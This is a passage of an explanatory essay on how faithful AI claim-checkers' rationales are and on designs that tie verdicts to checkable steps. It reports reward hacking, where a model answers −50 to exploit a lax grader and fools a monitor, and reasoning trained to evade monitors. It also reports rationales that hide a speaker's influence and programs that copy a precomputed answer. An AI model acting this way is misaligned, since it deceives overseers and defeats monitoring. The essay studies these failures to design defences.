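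An admission is therefore much more informative than silence. Suppose a speaker's name changes 10 percent of a checker's verdicts, and 54 percent of the affected rationales admit it, as with the professor's hint under Young's strict grader. If unaffected rationales never contain such an admission, a rationale that does not mention the name still has a chance of

(0.10 × 0.46) / (0.10 × 0.46 + 0.90) = 4.9 percent

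of hiding its influence. Reading the rationale and finding nothing has only halved the suspicion. With an admission rate of 0.4 percent, as for Gemma's metadata hint, it would hardly have changed it.

### What an editor, an auditor and an affected person need

An editor who publishes a verdict mainly needs an argument that holds up. If the accounts show cuts of 18 and 25 percent, the claim about the largest cut is false however the model came to reject it. Barez and colleagues discuss a similar defence of rationales in medicine, where a model may recall a diagnosis from similar cases and explain it with textbook knowledge that a doctor can then check.

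For this use, the rationale should be grounded and consistent, and the editor should check the evidence it omits as well as the evidence it cites. The published text should present the rationale as the case for the verdict, not as a record of how the model decided. An editor who reviews claims one at a time could still miss a pattern, such as the checker applying a stricter tolerance to one party's figures.

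Finding that pattern is the auditor's job, and it calls for testing monitorability with interventions. The auditor needs to know how often a speaker's name or a user's opinion changes verdicts, and how often someone reading the rationales could have noticed. This does not require every rationale to be faithful. Rates over many claims are suitable here, provided that the auditor also reports reruns and the grading rule. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found everyday cases where the reasoning gave no false cause but a reader still could not have predicted from it what the model would do, which is a reason to test beyond planted cues.

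Someone harmed by a verdict, such as the mayor in the bus-budget case or a person whose post carries a "false" label, has a stronger claim to a faithful explanation. They may want to contest the decision, and if the model did not rely on the argument it gave, they could end up disputing the wrong point. They need to know which factors decided their own case, including any that should not have counted. They can't learn that from an admission rate of 70 percent across other people's cases or from a label based on how the rationale reads.

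No current test can certify a single rationale to that standard, but the operator can rerun the disputed case with the person's name removed and report what happened. If the verdict stayed the same in all 20 reruns, the true rate at which removing the name changes the verdict could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The result would also apply only to the effect of the name. The person should also be able to have someone else decide the claim again from the evidence, without seeing the model's verdict or rationale.

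## Making the verdict rest on the checks

Since no test can certify an individual rationale, it makes sense to build the checker so that fewer things can affect the verdict without showing up in the record. A builder can keep cues out of the prompts, have software compute the verdict, or choose the evidence and lock it before the model gives an opinion. These measures guarantee only narrow things, such as which text a step received. Training and steering target the rationale itself, but they only change how often a model discloses an influence.

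### Separate prompts for separate questions

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes factored decomposition, a method in which a model answers sub-questions without seeing the question they came from. The model first receives the question and lists sub-questions, and software puts each one into a fresh prompt for the model to answer. The model then updates the list, copying earlier answers into later questions, until it judges that it has enough to answer the original question. Finally, it receives the original question with all the sub-questions and answers, and picks an option.

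Radhakrishnan and colleagues studied how separate prompts, which Chain-of-Verification used to improve factual accuracy, affect the faithfulness of the reasoning. In one test they inserted mistakes into the reasoning, and in another they had the user suggest a wrong answer. The experiments used one Anthropic model, which shares a base model with Claude 1.3, and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets.

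| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one prompt | Sub-questions in separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate prompts lowered accuracy by about 4 points but reduced the damage from the user's suggestion by more than half. Splitting the question within one prompt made that damage worse, so the protection seems to come from using separate prompts. The greater effect of inserted mistakes suggests that the verdict rests more on the checks, but it also means that real mistakes would matter more.

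The remaining loss of 9.2 points probably occurred because the user's suggestion was still in the prompt when the model chose its sub-questions and when it picked the final answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also noticed that the answers to the sub-questions sometimes supported more than one option, and that the model then picked one without discussing the others.

A claim checker can close most of this gap by leaving the speaker's name and the user's opinion out of every prompt, including the last. With separate prompts, an answer cannot depend on text that its own prompt did not contain. The wording of a question can still include a cue, as in "Did the mayor exaggerate the cut?" A neutral question would be "By what percentage did the bus budget fall in 2023?"

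These figures come from one old model tested on quiz questions, so they are better evidence that the mechanism works than of how much a current claim checker would gain.

### Letting software compute the verdict

ProgramFC and the argument trees both compute their verdicts, which makes the last step fully explicit. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed this kind of design to get faithful explanations. A language model translates the question into a chain of symbolic steps, and a deterministic solver derives the answer from the chain. The method was also more accurate than an ordinary chain of thought on 9 of the paper's 10 benchmarks. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) lists Python, the logic language Datalog and the planning language PDDL as suitable for writing the symbolic steps.

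Lyu and colleagues state that the design guarantees a faithful explanation of the answer. The guarantee covers how the answer is computed from the symbolic chain, but not why the model wrote that chain. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar system, promises faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". If the formulation is wrong, the program still explains how the answer was computed, but it has solved a different problem.

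Claim checking leaves a larger gap because the program's inputs are often judgments too. The items in a computed verdict on the bus-budget claim would come from the following sources.

| Item | Source | Can the speaker's name affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 41, 40 and 30 million | The model copies them from the accounts | Yes, but anyone can compare them with the accounts |
| Cuts of 18 and 25 percent | Software calculates them | Only through the copied figures |
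| "20 percent" means 18 to 22 | The model or the builder decides | Yes, if the model decides claim by claim |
| The accounts do not settle whether the mayor made the cut | The model judges | Yes |
| "Refuted" | A fixed rule | Only through the rows above |

Suppose the 2011 cut had never happened and the accounts named the mayor, so the verdict depended on the tolerance. A model biased against the mayor might accept 18 to 22 percent when a resident makes the claim, but only 19 to 21 percent when the mayor does. The program would then support the resident's claim and refute the same claim from the mayor. Readers could inspect every line of both programs, and every calculation would be right, but neither program would include the speaker.

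An auditor comparing the two programs would spot the different tolerances more easily than in two pieces of prose. The judgment about the mayor is harder to inspect because the program records only the model's answer, "undecided", which is as opaque as a verdict on the whole claim would be. Computing the verdict therefore helps most when it leaves the model only small tasks that someone can check, such as copying four numbers.

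### Programs that only repeat the model's answer

A program can also print an answer that the model had already worked out in its reasoning. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, looked for this in 2,000 outputs from three reasoning models. The tasks were scheduling, logic puzzles and planning, and the models were instructed to write a program and leave the solving to it. In 85 percent of cases, the models still tried to solve the problem in their reasoning, and in 77 percent they stated a complete answer there.

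Most programs then worked out the answer independently. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, or 9 percent, copied at least part of the answer from the reasoning, and 47 of those just printed it. When the reasoning had reached a wrong answer, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, compared with 32 percent of the 84 that computed their own. When the reasoning was right, all 26 programs that printed its answer were correct, so a builder who measured only accuracy would not notice that they computed nothing.

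Programs labeled independent were not fully independent of the reasoning either, since 37 of the 84 just mentioned produced the same wrong answer. The model may have misread the problem the same way both times, or the program may have taken something from the reasoning that the language model labeling the programs did not detect.

Warning the models not to solve the problem themselves reduced this behavior by only about a quarter. Replacing the problem's values with placeholders, and giving the program the values only when it ran, removed 97 percent of it without lowering accuracy. Similarly, in claim checking, the model could write the program from the claim alone, with blanks for the figures in the accounts. It would not have seen the 18 percent, so it could not adjust the tolerance to suit that figure. The protection would be weaker for a real city, because the model might remember the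 figure from training.

### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

When no program can make a judgment, a builder can at least require the model to commit to its evidence before it gives a verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, May 2026) tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model read a document and two summaries of it, then chose the better summary or declared a tie.

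In most of the experiments, a single language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have won. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The team then added labels that credited one summary to a language model and the other to older, non-generative software. The judges saw no labels, "true" labels, swapped labels, or placebo badges that sounded credible but contained no information. In a fifth condition, they judged with swapped labels and then again after the team corrected the labels.

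Tapwal and colleagues compared three prompts. The direct prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The criteria-based prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third, called Proof-Before-Preference, had the judge write notes on each criterion and support them with quotations. The notes were then locked, and the judge used only them to score both summaries from 0 to 5, with the totals deciding the verdict.

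| Prompt | Verdicts changed after the correction | Ties without labels | Verdicts that moved towards a padded summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 76–85% | 0% | 4–11% |
| Criteria-based | 76–82% | 71–84% | 9–14% |
| Locked notes | 5–22% | 82–94% | 0–2% |

The ranges run from the lowest to the highest of the five judges. Locked notes did best in every column. The criteria-based prompt was more easily swayed than the direct one when the team padded a summary with redundant text, perhaps because a judge can credit length under a criterion such as completeness. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had much the same effect. A list of criteria can therefore give a judge a plausible reason to count cues such as length or tone.

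Some of the stability may come from the ties. A judge that always answered "tie" would never change its verdict, whatever the labels. Ties were usually correct here, but a claim checker that answered "not enough evidence" to every claim would be just as stable but useless. A test of locked notes on claims should therefore measure accuracy and abstentions as well as stability.

The large effect of the correction is also hard to interpret. With the direct prompt, Mistral-7B preferred the first summary in all 1,000 comparisons under both the swapped and the "true" labels. Correcting the labels should then have changed nothing, yet 76 percent of its verdicts changed. The same happened with Zephyr-7B, where 82 percent changed. If these figures come from the same pairs, the judges may have responded more to being corrected than to the content of the labels. The study cannot separate these two effects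 because none of its five conditions had a judge decide again with the labels unchanged.

The comparison with the criteria-based prompt barely tests reasoning by criteria. The paper describes that prompt as requiring notes and scores before the verdict, but the printed version only lists the criteria, and its output format puts the verdict before the explanation.

One of the main measures can also mislead, because it ignores how many verdicts moved. It is the share of moved verdicts that went towards the labelled favourite. With locked notes, the "true" labels moved 10 of Qwen's 1,000 verdicts towards the favourite and 3 the other way, for a score of 10/13, or 0.77. With the direct prompt, 290 verdicts moved, all towards the favourite, for a score of 1.00. The scores are fairly close, although 29 times as many verdicts moved towards the favourite with the direct prompt. The paper gives no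 confidence intervals, and comparing summaries is a different task from checking claims.

Locking also leaves the labels visible to the judge. The printed template for locked notes contains them, so a judge could slant its notes from the start. In a claim checker, the notes should come from a prompt without the speaker's name.

The other danger is that the notes leave something out, because the later steps cannot recover it. If a claim uses a word such as "largest", the notes should cover the whole record before they are locked. Locking does prevent the model from picking new evidence to suit a verdict, as long as the scoring step receives only the notes.

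### Training the model to disclose influences

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, February 2026) directly trains a model to reveal more of what influenced its answer, an effect none of the designs above has. It rewards reasoning that lets another model, the simulator, predict what the first model would have answered if the prompt had been different.

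Applied to the bus-budget claim, the training would work like this:

1. The checker judges the claim with the speaker's name in the prompt, then without it. Suppose it answers "refuted" with the name and "supported" without.
2. The simulator reads the prompt with the name, the rationale and the verdict, and predicts the verdict without the name.
3. If the rationale discusses only the budget figures, the simulator will probably predict "refuted", which is wrong. The rationale counts as unfaithful.
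4. The checker rewrites its own rationale to state the name's influence, with up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the rewritten rationale more likely and the original less likely. The whole process then repeats for up to six rounds.

Rationales that report an influence where there was none also mislead the simulator, so the model cannot do well by blaming the speaker every time. The score reflects this. It is the geometric mean

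G = √(share of influenced cases detected × share of uninfluenced cases cleared),

which is zero for a model that always reports an influence.

In Hase and Potts's experiments, training raised the score by about 35 points on cases with planted cues, but by only 2 points on more general changes to the question, such as replacing "most" with "least". They tested models with up to 235 billion parameters. One of their datasets, SNLI, is close to claim checking because the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

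The improvement did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer. This gap is serious for claim checking, because distrust of a speaker is a reason to reject a claim and so is probably more like those cues than like a professor's endorsement. The training also does not address the influence itself, so a trained checker may defer to the user as much as before. But an editor who reads that it deferred can remove the user's opinion and run the claim again.

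### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Hase and Potts need pairs of prompts. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use a reward that requires no pairs and no labels. It measures how much a particular piece of reasoning tells an observer about the output that followed. For a rationale r and a verdict v on the claim and evidence x, with 16 rationales r₁ to r₁₆ sampled for the same claim, the core of the reward is

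log P(v | x, r) − log [(P(v | x, r₁) + … + P(v | x, r₁₆)) / 16].

If the model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.95 after this rationale but only 0.50 on average across all 16 rationales, the reward is log(0.95/0.50) = 0.64. If the probability is 0.95 after all 16, the reward is zero because the choice of rationale made no difference.

A claim checker will often face claims that the evidence clearly settles, such as one that depends on comparing two budget entries. Every sensible rationale then leads to the same verdict and gets no reward, however accurately it describes the comparison. The reward could even favour giving different verdicts on the same claim in different attempts, as long as each rationale announces its verdict. A second reward for correct verdicts should discourage this, but a builder would need to check that it does. Anwar and colleagues looked for such artificial variety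 on science questions and found no sign of it.

They tested the reward on small Qwen models in settings that allowed cheating. In one math task, the grader accepted any negative number as correct. One problem asked how much of a smaller snowball is left when half of a larger one has melted. The model reasoned about volumes, concluded that half was left, and then answered −50. A monitor model that read the reasoning judged the solution genuine.

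With the new reward, the model wrote similar reasoning and answered 1/2, which matched that reasoning. The correct answer was 1/5, so tying the output to the reasoning made the model more honest in this case but not more accurate.

In the coding and mathematics tasks, the reward largely prevented cheating and kept the monitor accurate. In a third task, translating mathematical statements into a formal language, it reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The team also explained to a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, how the reward favoured predictable answers. After this, the share of its chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8 to as much as 55.1 percent, though a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1 percent.

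The method makes the reasoning longer. In another version of the paper, Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly, which cut its median reasoning from 886 to 256 tokens and lowered its completeness score from 0.89 to 0.74. Training with the new reward then raised the score to 0.86 and the median to 598 tokens.

The main limit for claim checking is that reasoning can predict a verdict perfectly and still leave out what caused it, such as the speaker's name. Anwar and colleagues note that a post-hoc explanation can meet their condition, and that it is unclear whether their analysis applies to monitoring how a model reached its output.

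### When the reward is for looking honest

The same experiments show how a more obvious approach, rewarding reasoning that a monitor approves of, can fail. On the coding task, the model cheated less for about the first 400 training steps, then learned to write reasoning that got past the monitor and went back to cheating. On all three tasks, the monitor became less accurate than when the model trained on the task reward alone.

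Even if the monitor never sees the reasoning, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also start to write safe-looking reasoning, according to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. The habit can carry over, or training can reinforce safe-looking reasoning because it makes a safe-looking output more likely.

Suppose a fact-checking organisation trains its checker on editors' ratings, and the editors prefer rationales that discuss only the evidence. The organisation may unintentionally teach the checker to leave the speaker out of its rationales while still treating the speaker as a reason to doubt the claim. Hase and Potts avoid this problem because their reward depends on what the model does when the cue is removed, not on how the rationale sounds.

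### Steering towards disclosure

Steering can also push a model towards mentioning cues without training it. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (July 2026), Nguyen, Cox and colleagues tested how widely this works. The steering vector they added was the average difference in activations between reasoning that mentioned a cue and reasoning that did not.

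It worked reliably in only one of three models, Gemma-3 12B, and mainly on one dataset, the MMLU exam. On MMLU, the share of chains of thought that mentioned the cue rose by 26 percentage points. When the model chose the cued answer, it left the cue out 5 percent of the time, down from 31 percent. On the two other datasets, mentions rose by 6 to 10 points. In the two smaller models, the effect was mostly near zero.

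Where steering worked, vectors built from one cue or dataset worked about as well on others, and so did a vector built from a general sentence about considering the hints in a problem. Steering did not make the model choose the cued answer much more often, so it seems to have affected what the model wrote more than what it relied on. The side effects were modest. Accuracy fell by at most 7 points, and 2 to 3 percent more of the outputs were repetitive or incoherent.

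However, the study counted any mention of the cue, not only admissions that it influenced the answer, and included cases where the cue had not changed the answer. Some of the extra mentions may therefore describe an influence that never existed. A single small model, GPT-5 nano, did all the grading, with no human labels to check it against.

### An order of steps for a claim checker

The designs complement each other because each addresses a problem that another leaves unsolved. The order below puts every decision before the information that could improperly affect it. None of the studies tested the whole sequence, so it is an inference that the combination works, even where evidence supports the individual parts.

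| Step | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|
| 1. Remove the speaker, the outlet and the user's opinion from every prompt, unless the claim cannot be understood without them | Certain for the text removed, though the claim's wording may still hint at its source |
| 2. Write the sub-claims, the tolerances and the combining rule before the model sees the evidence | Inferred from the placeholder test by Amonkar and colleagues on puzzles and schedules |
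| 3. Collect quotations for each sub-claim, have software confirm that they are in the source, and lock them | Locking tested by Tapwal and colleagues on summaries, inferred for claims |
| 4. Judge each sub-claim in its own prompt, from its own quotations | Tested by Radhakrishnan and colleagues on quiz questions with one 2023 model, inferred for claims |
| 5. Have software do the arithmetic and apply the rule | Certain from the partial answers onwards |
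| 6. Build the published rationale from the quotations, the partial answers and the rule, with no fresh explanation from the model | Inferred |
| 7. Put the cues back, one prompt at a time, and compare the verdicts with plain reruns | Cue tests are well established, but locating the step this way is inferred |

For the bus-budget claim, step 2 would set the range at 18 to 22 percent and establish the rule that one false part refutes the claim. Step 3 would lock both entries from the accounts, and step 4 would leave the part about the mayor undecided. Software would then calculate 18 and 25 percent and return "refuted". The published rationale would contain those figures and the rule, and a reader could redo the derivation by hand.

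As with any split claim, comparing the result with a verdict on the whole claim is still worthwhile. Training the model to disclose a cue's influence makes more sense as a later addition, for cues that have to stay in the prompt. For example, if a claim begins "I cut the bus budget", the checker needs to know who is speaking. If the model disclosed in its rationale that the speaker had influenced the verdict, an editor would know which verdicts to review.
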